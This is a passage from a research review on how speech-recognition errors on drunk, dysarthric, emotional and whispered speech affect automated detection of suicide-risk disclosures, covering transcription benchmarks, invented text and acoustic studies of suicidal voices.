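Knowing that a caller is drunk could help an assistant judge risk, but people are poor at detecting drunkenness by ear. In *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2011) played recordings from the Alcohol Language Corpus to 79 listeners, who classified 55.8% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best listener reached 70.0%, and a classifier using 4,368 acoustic features reached 66.6%.

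Later results on the same corpus are only a little higher. Amato, Cesarini and colleagues trained a neural network to ignore differences between individual voices, and reported an accuracy slightly above 70% in *Beyond breathalyzers* (2025). With a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, and one caller in ten drunk, about four in five alarms would be false.

The 2025 tongue-twister study reports a best F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it can make a program look better than it is. If half of the recordings were of drunk speakers, a program that labelled every speaker drunk would score 0.67.

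Much higher accuracy is possible at high doses. *Smartphones and smart speakers may be able to detect alcohol intoxication* (Flynn, 2023) describes a study in which researchers from Stanford Medicine and the University of Toronto recorded 18 adults reading tongue twisters before drinking and for up to seven hours afterwards. *Scientists develop method to identify drunk individuals by analyzing their voice* (PsyPost, 2024) reports that their model was 98% accurate. But the participants had drunk enough vodka to bring their breath alcohol above 0.20%, and the researchers called the study a proof of concept.

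Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, also tested 18 people, but at an alcohol level of about 0.08%, the US driving limit. The participants read short phrases and voice commands while sober and again about half an hour after drinking. The researchers always tested the classifier on a person whose recordings it had not been trained on, which is the situation an assistant faces with a new caller. The best version had an AUC of 0.65 and an accuracy of 61%. It separated some people's drunk and sober speech clearly and failed with others. Subtracting a sober sample of the same person's voice made little difference.

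The choice of acoustic features mattered more. The best results came from WavLM, a speech model whose training preserves differences between speakers. Features from wav2vec2, which emphasise the identity of the words, gave an AUC of only about 0.55. Greer and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise words regardless of who is speaking, or how, can remove the variation that reveals intoxication. A model that recognises words well may therefore be poor at detecting drunkenness. Detecting slurred speech also does not guarantee that an assistant will act on it.

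All of these experiments used alcohol, and their results may not apply to opioids or sedatives. Researchers can give volunteers a measured amount of vodka under supervision, but they cannot ethically give them an overdose. Someone who has overdosed may also become drowsy and stop talking, leaving no speech to transcribe.

### Slurring from illness

Dysarthria is slurred or imprecise speech caused by damage to the nerves or muscles used in speaking. Transcription tests on dysarthric speech are directly relevant to people with the condition who seek help by voice. They also show roughly how transcription is affected as slurring gets worse, although intoxication may alter speech in other ways.

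The Speech Accessibility Project collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or a past stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used about 415 hours of speech from 524 of these people. Without further training, Whisper-large-v2 had a word error rate (WER) of 17.8% on the final test. The newer Whisper-large-v3 did worse, at 22.8%. The winning team further trained a different recogniser on the project's recordings, and it reached 8.1% on speakers who were not in its training data.

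This shows how much suitable training data can help, but the average does not represent people with severe slurring. About three quarters of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that clinicians' intelligibility ratings for the utterances cluster heavily at the mildest of seven levels. The scoring was also lenient, because evaluators compared each output with two reference transcripts, one with hesitations and one without, and kept the better score.

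In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems on 732 utterances from TORGO, a collection of dysarthric speech. The speakers had cerebral palsy or ALS. They ran the tests in September 2025 and separated the results by severity of dysarthria. The table gives the WER for five of the systems.

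| System | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |

Most systems transcribed almost every word correctly when dysarthria was mild, but when it was severe, even the best would make about six errors in a twelve-word sentence. GPT-4o and Gemini can draw on a large language model's knowledge of what people are likely to say, but this gave them no advantage on severe dysarthria. GPT-4o sometimes responded to unclear English by writing in another language. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech word for word lowered its word error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%. A similar instruction did not consistently help Gemini.

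These figures come from only eight speakers, and the systems tested have since had successors. Two speakers had mild dysarthria, two moderate and four severe. Average WER among the four with severe dysarthria ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%, so a severity label alone is not enough to predict how well a system will work for a particular caller. Alsayegh and Masood also excluded utterances of fewer than three words, so the test does not cover a caller who can manage only "help me".

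### Shouting, fear and sobbing

Angry and sad people tend to say different things, so researchers studying emotional speech need to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the words. *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) introduces BERSt, a collection of recordings in which 98 professional actors use the same 14 phrases for every emotion. The phrases were deliberately odd, such as "hungry action hippos fruit", so that a recogniser could not guess the words from context. The actors recorded themselves at home on their phones, speaking, shouting and screaming each phrase, with the phone anywhere from beside the face to the far side of a wall.

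The table compares the word error rates of two speech recognisers, Nvidia's FastConformer and a fast version of Whisper. The figures combine all loudness levels and phone positions.

| Intended emotion | Whisper turbo | FastConformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 22.3% | 34.4% |
| Disgust | 23.3% | 34.7% |
| Anger | 26.0% | 40.5% |
| Joy | 30.2% | 44.0% |
| Surprise | 32.9% | 46.7% |
| Fear | 34.1% | 45.4% |
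| Sadness | 39.1% | 39.1% |

Whisper transcribed sad speech least accurately, whereas FastConformer did worse on surprise and fear than on sadness. The people who prepared the recordings noticed that many actors had performed sadness as loud sobbing, which was easy to confuse with joy or anger. A service that chooses a recogniser for its accuracy on fearful speech could therefore get worse results on sobbing, or the reverse.

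Shouting and distance had large effects too. Whisper turbo had a WER of 23.3% on speech that was not shouted and 37.4% on shouted speech. Its WER rose from 22.4% with the phone near the body to 45.3% with the phone outside the room. Someone who has collapsed out of reach of their phone might have to shout from another room. Background voices also increase errors. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, eleven recognisers had WERs of 38.7% to 94.9% on speech recorded by a distant microphone while several other people were talking.

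The error rates in BERSt are probably higher than they would be for ordinary sentences. Even with neutral, unshouted speech and the phone close by, Whisper turbo had a word error rate of 17.9%, partly because the phrases made no sense and some phones were in bags or pockets. The differences between emotions are more informative than the rates themselves.

In *ASR for Affective Speech*, Wu and Lee (2026) kept the words constant in another way, by having three speech synthesisers read the same sentences with different emotions. The speech model Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 1.7% on the original human recordings and 3.6% to 9.2% on the synthetic versions. Most errors were wrong words, not missing ones, so the transcripts could still look complete. Some of the increase may come from the artificial voices rather than the emotion, because the synthetic speech included neutral readings and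 much of the rest expressed little emotion.

### Neutral speech and short utterances

When the words vary, emotional speech can be easier to transcribe than neutral speech. Li's doctoral thesis, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2025), examined laboratory recordings of conversations from the IEMOCAP collection. The WER was 22.8% for angry speech, 29.5% for sad, 36.3% for neutral and 38.9% for happy. In dialogue from a television series, neutral speech again had a higher WER than angry or sad speech.

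Li's explanation is that neutral speech contained more short utterances. A recogniser uses the surrounding words to work out an unclear one, and a short utterance has few surrounding words. On the laboratory recordings, wav2vec2 had a WER of 46.4% for utterances of up to ten words and 25.0% for the longest.

But utterance length can account for only part of the result. Short utterances made up 60.5% of the neutral speech and 44.8% of the angry speech. Given wav2vec2's error rates at each length, this difference would raise the WER for neutral speech by roughly 3 points, but the gap between neutral and angry speech was 13.5 points. Happy speech also had fewer short utterances than neutral speech, yet its WER was higher. The rest of the gap between neutral and angry speech could come from very short utterances such as "yeah", from the choice of words or from anger making people speak more loudly.

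Li also found that the words most likely to appear in a disclosure may be harder to transcribe. On average, four recognisers got 36% of strongly unpleasant words in the laboratory recordings wrong, compared with 26% of strongly pleasant ones. The recognisers' confidence scores did not reliably indicate errors. One recogniser's scores averaged 0.97 for correct words and 0.87 for wrong ones. These were mostly older recognisers, and Whisper made far fewer errors overall, but the effect of length appeared in all four.

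### Whispered speech

Someone may whisper to an assistant because a partner or parent is in the next room. The vocal cords do not vibrate in a whisper, so the sound has no pitch and little energy. *Beyond Word Error Rate* includes tests on EARS, a collection in which 107 people read the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. Every system had a WER of 2.5% or less on the normal readings.

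Whispering raised the word error rate (WER) much more for some systems than for others. The increase was less than one percentage point for recognisers from Google, Meta and ElevenLabs, and for two from OpenAI. Zoom's WER rose from 0.9% to 25.0%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which had some of the lowest error rates in the tests across ethnic groups, went from 1.1% to 32.0%. Almost all of the additional errors were missing words.

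Qwen missed whispered words mostly because the researchers ran it behind a speech detector that discarded quiet sound. On a smaller set of 16 whispered messages, a more permissive detector setting reduced the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. Placing a voice activity detector in front of Whisper similarly raised its WER on the whispered EARS recordings from 11.5% to 42.9%. A developer who adds such a detector to stop Whisper from inventing text during silence may therefore make it miss people who whisper.

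Words missing from the end of a transcript are hard to notice. Two AssemblyAI models cut at least the last three words from 4 of the 16 whispered messages. If that happened to "I do not want to be here when the kids get home", the transcript sent to the language model would not mention the children's return.

### Acted and real distress

Whispering on request is physically much like any other whispering, so the EARS results should apply fairly well to people who whisper to avoid being overheard. The main difference is that the EARS speakers read a well-known passage in a soundproof studio.

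Acted crying is a weaker substitute. Real crying can block the nose, tighten the throat and break a word in two, and an actor who has to deliver a complete phrase may avoid all of this. But the BERSt actors also had to shout and scream, which may have made their sadness louder than much real grief. Nobody has yet checked whether listeners recognise the emotions the actors intended. The error rate for sobbing in BERSt could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for real callers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests recognisers separately on high-arousal negative emotions, such as panic, and low-arousal ones, such as quiet despair.

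Panic and grief can also make people speak in fragments, repeat themselves or abandon a sentence halfway through. BERSt deliberately excludes this by fixing in advance what speakers say. Li's recordings include it, but they come from laboratory conversations, online monologues and television. Neither set of tests measures the combined effect of a distorted voice and an utterance too short to provide much context, as when a caller gets out three words between sobs.

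## How transcription errors become missed cases and false alarms

Whether a transcription error matters depends on what the risk classifier does with the damaged text. A simple calculation, using invented figures for the classifier, illustrates this. Suppose a caller says "I took all my tablets", and the recogniser has the same chance of getting each of the five words wrong, regardless of the others. If that chance equals the word error rate (WER), the whole sentence survives with probability

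(1 − WER)⁵.

Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 2.79% for white speakers and 8.45% for Black speakers with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. At those rates the sentence survives with probability 0.87 and 0.64. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90% of intact disclosures and 30% of damaged ones. If *p* is the probability of survival, the share of disclosures it misses is

0.10*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*),

or about 18% for the first group and 31% for the second. With perfect transcripts it would miss 10% of both. A gap of less than 6 percentage points in WER has become a gap of more than 13 points in missed disclosures, because one wrong word in five is enough to damage the sentence.

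The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Missed at 2.79% WER | Missed at 8.45% WER |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors are independent; classifier flags 30% of damaged disclosures | 18% | 31% |
| Errors are independent; classifier flags 80% of damaged disclosures | 11% | 14% |
| Disclosures are either intact or wholly garbled; classifier flags no garbled ones | 13% | 18% |

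The second row would apply if most errors were trivial, as when "my tablets" becomes "the tablets". The third row would apply if errors were clustered, ruining a few sentences and leaving most untouched.

### Clustered errors and repeated disclosures

Recordings of real therapy suggest that errors cluster. Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, ran Google's recogniser on 100 counselling sessions from US colleges. The average word error rate (WER) was 25%. A psychologist read 20 of the transcripts and marked 97 sentences about harm to the speaker or to others. These sentences had a mean WER of 34% but a median of 16%. Half of them therefore had few errors or none, but in some others the recogniser got every word wrong.

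The 34% error rate does not show that sentences about harm are harder to transcribe. The difference from 25% was not statistically significant. Also, the 25% is an average over whole sessions, while the 34% is an average over single sentences, so a few short, badly transcribed sentences can raise it considerably.

When transcription errors cluster, fewer disclosures are missed at a given WER, but the same people may be missed repeatedly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of disorganised speech in mental illness, found that a Whisper-based recogniser made more errors with people whose thinking clinicians rated as more disordered. A service could therefore have a low average error rate and still miss disclosures from the callers who are most unwell.

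People can also disclose more than once. The 97 sentences came from 10 of the 20 sessions, about ten each, and patients spoke 52 of them. In the independent-error example, a caller in the second group who disclosed twice would be missed both times in about 10% of cases, compared with 31% for a single disclosure. Repetition probably helps less than this in practice, because whatever garbled the first sentence, such as sobbing or a bad line, may garble the next. Someone may also tell an assistant only once, whereas a counselling session lasts about 45 minutes and the therapist asks follow-up questions.

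Miner and colleagues also counted errors on individual words. Speakers used "dead", "death", "depression", "died" or "suicide" 103 times, and the recogniser transcribed 86 of them correctly. It wrote one of these words 18 times when nobody had said it. A classifier that relied on these keywords would have missed the 17 that were not transcribed and flagged the 18 that were never spoken. The researchers concluded that the technology might not be ready to monitor the safety of individual patients.

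Recognisers have improved since then. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, a proof-of-concept study, the mean WER over six interviews was 9.4%. Some of the errors still affected the clinical picture. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters, so a reader would have thought he had failed.

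### Errors that context can repair

A language model can often work out what a speaker meant despite a transcription error. In one of the therapy transcripts, "hurt" became "dirt" in the question "Do you have any plans to hurt yourself?" "Dirt" makes no sense there, and "hurt" is the obvious replacement. A risk classifier built on a large language model would probably still recognise the topic, while a keyword search for "hurt" would miss it.

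Repair is much less likely when the error also makes sense, as when "sixty" tablets become "sixteen". Context also helps the recogniser less when a speaker's slip is itself a real word. In *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, WhisperX wrote the intended word for 81% of slips in which the speaker got a sound wrong, but only 43% of slips in which the speaker used the wrong word. For another 26% of the wrong-word slips, it wrote neither what the speaker had said nor what they had meant.

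Errors in negation can cause false alarms and missed cases even when the classifier interprets the transcript correctly. If the recogniser drops "not" from "I'm not going to hurt myself", the denial becomes a disclosure and the classifier raises a false alarm. If the recogniser adds "not" to a disclosure, the classifier may miss the risk.

Ellis and colleagues, whose study supplied the "extra bleeding" example, asked two clinicians to judge 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech. Some came from live calls in which an AI agent checked on people after cataract surgery, and the rest came from mock consultations. The clinicians decided whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. Most errors had no impact, and WER was a poor guide to which ones did. Measures of similarity in meaning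 did somewhat better, but none was reliable. This weakens a more hopeful finding from Miner and colleagues, that sentences about harm kept their meaning better than other sentences, because it relied on an automatic similarity score.

Ellis and colleagues then adjusted a language model's instructions until it could make the same judgment. It matched the clinicians' agreed labels in 90% of 50 test cases. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller and cheaper scoring model that distinguishes between errors of wording, errors that change how a listener takes the message, and errors that change the eventual outcome. Because both tools need the correct transcript for comparison, they can help a developer choose a recogniser before launch but cannot warn an assistant during a call that it has misheard someone.

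### Classifiers run on faulty transcripts

The most direct way to measure the effect of errors is to give a classifier accurate and faulty transcripts of the same speech. Researchers have done this more thoroughly for emotion and Alzheimer's disease than for suicide risk.

In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts*, Li, Bell and Lai (2024) transcribed laboratory dialogues with eleven speech recognisers and trained a text classifier to label each utterance as angry, happy, sad or neutral. The classifier was right 63.2% of the time with human transcripts and 62.95% with transcripts that had a word error rate (WER) of 12.3%. At a WER of 40.3%, accuracy fell to 52.8%. Adding features from the audio reduced the largest loss from 10.4 percentage points to about 4, because transcription errors don't change the audio.

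Accuracy did not always fall as WER rose. Transcripts from the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 27.0% and gave an accuracy of 59.5%, while another recogniser's transcripts had a lower WER of 21.9% but gave a lower accuracy of 57.4%. On a collection of online video monologues, one Whisper model's transcripts produced slightly better results than the human ones. Li and colleagues suggest that some misheard words happened to indicate the right emotion.

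In Alzheimer's research, people describe a picture and a classifier checks their words for signs of the disease. In *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019) added errors to accurate transcripts, one type at a time. Deleting words at a rate of 40% lowered the classifier's F1 score by more than 10%, while substitutions at the same rate lowered it by 6.3% and insertions by 2.8%. Deletions did the most harm because the classifier relied on sentence structure, which missing words disrupt. When a real speech recogniser produced the transcripts, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%.

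Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found no loss of accuracy. Their recogniser had a WER of 33.9%, yet the classifier was right for 42 of 48 people with either kind of transcript, and 40 of its 48 decisions stayed the same. The recogniser made most of its errors on common words such as "the". For words naming things in the picture, such as "cookie" and "sink", the WER was only 14.3% among the people whose classification did not change.

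Accuracy was unchanged, but the errors shifted towards false alarms. With the faulty transcripts, the classifier missed one person with Alzheimer's instead of four, but wrongly flagged five healthy people instead of two. Garbled text apparently looked more like the speech of someone with the disease. In a group where half the people were ill, the two changes cancelled out. On a general-purpose assistant, where few users are in danger at any moment, a similar shift would add far more false alarms than correct alarms.

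These results carry over to suicide risk only in part. Signs of Alzheimer's are spread through a whole description, so a classifier can lose many words and still have enough evidence. *Rate My Therapist* found something similar in counselling sessions, where software judged a therapist's empathy almost as reliably as human raters despite many transcription errors. The evidence of suicidal thoughts, however, may be a single sentence. Kang and colleagues could also adapt their recogniser to people describing the same picture, but nobody can predict the words of a disclosure. Their finding about common words also needs care, because the standard list they used to identify unimportant words includes "not" and "no".

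The finding about deletions probably carries over, though for a different reason. A modern language model may handle broken grammar, but it cannot recover a method or a time that is missing entirely from the transcript. Which words are missing matters more than how many. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) tested language models on transcripts of older people's spontaneous speech with a WER of 8.6% to 10.1%. Nearly half of the errors were deletions, but Whisper tended to delete hesitations. Deleting "um" does not hide a plan, but it removes a sign that the person was struggling to speak.

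*Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses speech labelled for suicide risk. The recordings came without transcripts, so the researchers made them with two speech recognisers, Paraformer and Whisper. On one speaking task, the classifier did better with Paraformer's transcripts, so the choice of recogniser can affect the detection of suicide risk. But without accurate human transcripts for comparison, the study cannot show how many cases the classifier missed because of transcription errors. One transcribed answer reads, in English translation, "It's you who go to bed if you're unhappy." The speaker was probably describing their own way of coping, but the transcript makes it a remark about someone else.

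Speech-to-speech models work from audio but still have this problem. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 on spoken questions and found that it answered 93.8% correctly in a General American accent and 88.1% in a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. For both models, the rate of wrong answers was almost twice as high with the Mandarin accent. The test did not measure crisis recognition, but that also requires the model to understand the words.

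### Invented violence

A speech recogniser that adds words nobody said can cause a false alarm. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the study of aphasia recordings mentioned earlier, reports that in April and May 2023 OpenAI's Whisper service invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of those of other people, or 1.4% overall. The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful, and 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or demeaning stereotypes. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper transcribed the description and then added several sentences, including "so he killed a number of people".

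Together, the figures imply that errors put violent or similar content into roughly one transcript in 400. The recordings averaged ten seconds, so if the errors had occurred at random, someone who talked for five minutes would have had about a 7% chance of getting at least one such transcript. Much of this content would not have looked like a suicide threat, but some of it could have caused false alarms.

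The service soon improved. In December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings on which it had done so in the spring. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented nothing on the same 187. Both results somewhat overstate the services' reliability. The researchers had chosen these recordings because Whisper had failed on them, and its inventions varied from one run to the next, so some would have disappeared without any improvement. Other recognisers might fail on different recordings. In a random sample of 250 recordings from the full set, the December version produced one new case of invented text.

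In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, the same team (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six services tested in October 2023. Every service's WER was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia, but only Whisper invented text. The researchers confirmed 56 cases of invented text, 53 of which involved people with aphasia. Adding silence or making other small edits to some recordings produced more. The team identified the cases by hand because they knew of no automatic method that worked consistently.

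Since then, researchers have tried several ways of suppressing invented text:

- *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* compiles a list of phrases that Whisper often invents, so that software can delete them. This cannot catch a sentence that Whisper has never invented before.
- *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that records accurately when each word starts and ends. It produced no harmful inventions on the problem recordings from *Careless Whisper*, though it repeated phrases on ten of them. Its developers remove these repetitions by deleting any word that supposedly lasted less than 50 milliseconds.
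- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that distinguish recordings likely to produce invented text. Altering that activity as the model ran cut the share of speechless recordings for which Whisper-large-v3 produced text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

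In the last of these tests, more than a quarter of the recordings without speech still produced text. A service that uses Whisper therefore still needs a way to detect when a transcript may be wrong.

### What a system can do when it is unsure

Many recognisers can attach a confidence score to each word. Li and colleagues describe earlier work on emotion that used these scores to give doubtful words less weight. That would be risky in crisis detection because recognisers make more errors on strongly unpleasant words, as Li's thesis showed, and the system might discount the words that most suggest a crisis. A low score on a word like "kill" is a reason to find out more. Confidence scores also can't be used to find deleted words, since a word missing from the transcript has no score. A system could look for deletions by comparing the length of the speech with the number of words transcribed,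 because four seconds of continuous talking should produce more than two words.

Another approach is to transcribe the same audio more than once, which is how Koenecke and colleagues found invented text. In one recording, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The words actually spoken hardly changed between transcripts. A live system could treat any sentence that appears in only one of two transcripts as unreliable, though it would miss an invention that appeared in both.

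Using several transcripts can also recover a disclosure that one recogniser gets wrong. If two recognisers each had a WER of 8.45% and made unrelated errors, the chance that at least one would transcribe the five-word sentence correctly would be 87%, compared with 64% for one alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because sobbing or noise would often cause errors in both. If the system raises an alarm whenever either transcript contains a disclosure, it will miss fewer people, but it will also act on false disclosures from either recogniser. When the transcripts disagree, it is therefore better for the system to ask the speaker a question than to call an ambulance.

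Asking the caller to repeat what they said takes a few seconds and can correct both missed cases and false alarms. In the original example with a WER of 8.45%, about 25% of all disclosures are both damaged and missed. Suppose the system notices half of these and asks the caller to repeat them, and the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. The share of disclosures missed would fall from 31% to 23%. If half of the callers gave up when asked, it would fall only to 27%. This is realistic, because about half of the speakers in Liang and Wassink's survey said they stop using voice technology when it misunderstands them.

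When an assistant is unsure what it heard, the wording of its question could matter. If it says "Sorry, I didn't catch that", the person has to repeat something that may have been very hard to say. If it asks "Are you thinking about ending your life?", they need only answer yes or no, and they can correct the mistake if the recogniser garbled or invented their words. Recognisers often mishear very short answers, so an assistant on a phone could also show the two choices on the screen.

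## Clinical studies of the voices of suicidal people

When a speech recogniser garbles a disclosure, the recording still contains the person's voice. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for signs of suicide risk in the voice itself, regardless of the words, partly because people often hide suicidal thoughts. *Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk* (Min, Shin and colleagues, 2023) cites a literature review in which about half of patients had denied such thoughts in the week or month before their suicide. If suicidal thoughts changed the voice in ways people could not easily control, software might detect a risk that nobody had mentioned.

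### Acoustic features and what may change them

To speak, a person pushes air between the vocal folds in the larynx, which vibrate and produce a buzz. The throat, mouth and nose then shape the buzz into speech. Stress, low mood and fatigue can affect breathing, the muscles of the larynx and the movements of the tongue and jaw, so all of them may leave traces in a recording. Studies of suicide risk usually measure some of these features:

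| Feature | What it measures | Why it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (fundamental frequency) | How many times a second the vocal folds open and close | Arousal tenses the folds, which can make pitch higher or less steady; depression can make it low and flat |
| Jitter | Small differences in length between one vibration and the next | Tension or poor muscle control in the larynx, which listeners hear as roughness |
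| Shimmer | Small differences in strength between one vibration and the next | The same causes as jitter |
| Formants | The frequencies at which the throat and mouth resonate | Tense or slow muscles change the shape of the mouth and throat |
| Energy | The strength of the sound, roughly its loudness | Agitation can raise it and fatigue can lower it |
| Pauses | The number and length of silences | Slowed thought or difficulty finding words |
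| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) | The overall shape of the sound's spectrum | Changes in muscle tension and in the shape of the mouth and throat |

To calculate MFCCs, software cuts the recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long. It measures the energy of each slice in a series of frequency bands, spaced to resemble human hearing, and condenses the pattern into a short list of numbers. The first few numbers describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and later ones add finer detail. MFCCs are useful for recognising words and speakers but hard to interpret, because a clinician can't hear a change in the 22nd coefficient the way they can hear a long pause.

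The explanations in the table are plausible, but some predict opposite changes. Agitation should make a voice louder and higher, while slowed thought and fatigue should make it quieter and lower, and a suicidal person may be agitated, slowed down or both. The results also conflict. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies, including one in which Chilean university students at risk had a lower pitch when reading aloud, more jitter and lower formants. In a later study of adolescents, those at risk had a higher pitch, less jitter and higher formants. A third study, with only 20 participants, found signs of agitation in suicidal men and reduced expressiveness in suicidal women. A classifier trained on one of these groups could therefore misjudge people in another.

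### Comparing people with and without suicidal thoughts

Most studies use a case-control design. Researchers recruit people with suidical thoughts or recent suicidal behaviour and a comparison group without them, and assign participants to groups using a questionnaire or clinical interview. Everyone does the same speaking task, such as reading a passage, holding a vowel or answering questions. The researchers then train a classifier on the acoustic features of most participants' speech and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different divisions until every participant has been in the test group.

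*Detection of Suicide Risk Using Vocal Characteristics* (Iyer and Meyer, 2022) reviewed 21 studies with 1,734 participants. Its abstract gives median accuracies of 95% for timing features such as pauses, 90.3% for the distribution of energy across frequencies and 80% for MFCCs. Its results table gives lower medians for the same features, of 85.5%, 81.5% and 78.3% respectively. Marie and colleagues repeat the abstract's 95% and 90.3% in their own review.

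Even the lower figures are unreliable. Iyer and Meyer judged 12 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, nine at moderate risk and none at low risk. Most had fewer than 60 participants, and eight had comparison groups of fewer than ten. Fifteen used recordings from one of two American collections, so studies that seem to confirm each other may have analysed some of the same voices.

Small groups are a particular problem when researchers test many features. Suppose a study has ten suicidal and ten non-suicidal participants, and a feature is unrelated to suicide risk. The feature still has about a one in seven chance of separating the groups with an AUC of at least 0.7, in one direction or the other. A researcher who tested 60 such features could expect about eight to look useful.

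The shared collections may also have made the task too easy. One contains therapy sessions and suicide notes recorded by people who attempted or died by suicide hours to weeks later. The other contains interviews with depressed people who answered an advertisement for low-cost psychotherapy. If a study takes its suicidal speakers from the first and its depressed speakers from the second, a classifier can tell the groups apart by the room or the recording equipment. In one study Marie and colleagues reviewed, accuracy fell when the researchers corrected for the recording environment. The classifier may have been relying on that environment, although the correction could also have removed useful information about the voice.

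Four newer studies made their own recordings. Min and colleagues recorded clinical interviews with patients in Seoul who had mood disorders, mostly bipolar disorder. *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded patients with depression or bipolar disorder answering questions with positive, neutral or negative emotional content. *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had Chinese university students read 16 sentences into their own phones. *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded interviews with people with major depression about eight topics, such as a recent happy event and a childhood memory, and none of the main questions mentioned suicide.

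| Study | Participants | Definition of high risk | AUC from the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 104 patients, 348 recordings | A score of 15 or more out of 38 on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts | 0.62, with age, sex and past attempts included |
| Lin and colleagues | 60 patients, 22 at high risk | Medium or high risk in a structured interview | 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the questions |
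| Lyu and colleagues | 96 students, 48 with suicidal thoughts | A positive questionnaire, confirmed by a counsellor | 0.81 |
| Liu and colleagues | 248 patients, 92 at high risk | A clinician's rating and a questionnaire | 0.60 |

Liu and colleagues' study had the lowest AUC, but it also had the most participants and one of the most careful tests. They used only the training patients to choose features and set thresholds. At the threshold they chose, the voice classifier flagged 72% of high-risk patients but also 56% of low-risk ones. Lin and colleagues selected the features that differed significantly between their groups, then trained their classifier on them. If they selected those features using all 60 patients, as their description suggests, information about the test patients influenced the classifier and probably raised its score.

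Lin and colleagues' main result is an accuracy of 77.8% with negative questions, using a classifier that combined the voice with counts of different types of words. This result comes from the 60 patients in the study's first phase. The abstract mentions 90 patients, although the two phases add up to 98. The voice alone was 74.0% accurate, a difference of two or three patients, and labelling everyone low-risk would have been 63% accurate. The combined classifier had a lower AUC with negative questions (0.80) than with neutral ones (0.83).

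In the second phase, 38 other patients answered questions before and after a stressful task, in which they gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. Accuracy was 67% to 68% before the task and 71% to 72% after it. The researchers concluded that speech under stress reveals more about suicide risk. But 26 of the 38 patients were at high risk, so labelling everyone high-risk would have been 68% accurate, and the highest AUC, 0.75, came from a session before the task.

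### Depression as an alternative explanation

Many people with suicidal thoughts are depressed, and depression changes the voice. Marie and colleagues describe a comparison in which depressed patients spoke more slowly than healthy people, with lower and flatter pitch and more jitter and shimmer. A classifier trained on suicidal patients and healthy volunteers could therefore learn to detect depression. In an older study from their review, a classifier was 85% accurate at distinguishing suicidal patients from healthy people, but only 75% accurate at distinguishing them from depressed patients who were not suicidal.

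Studying only patients does not solve the problem if those at higher risk are also more depressed. In the Seoul study, the high-risk group scored an average of 17.7 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire and the low-risk group 10.7. Liu and colleagues reduced this difference by including only people with at least moderate depression, but their high-risk patients still had more severe symptoms. In their study, a depression questionnaire without its question about suicide identified high-risk patients with an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.604 for the voice. As far as this study could measure, about ten minutes of speech gave no more information about suicide risk than a questionnaire about other symptoms of depression.

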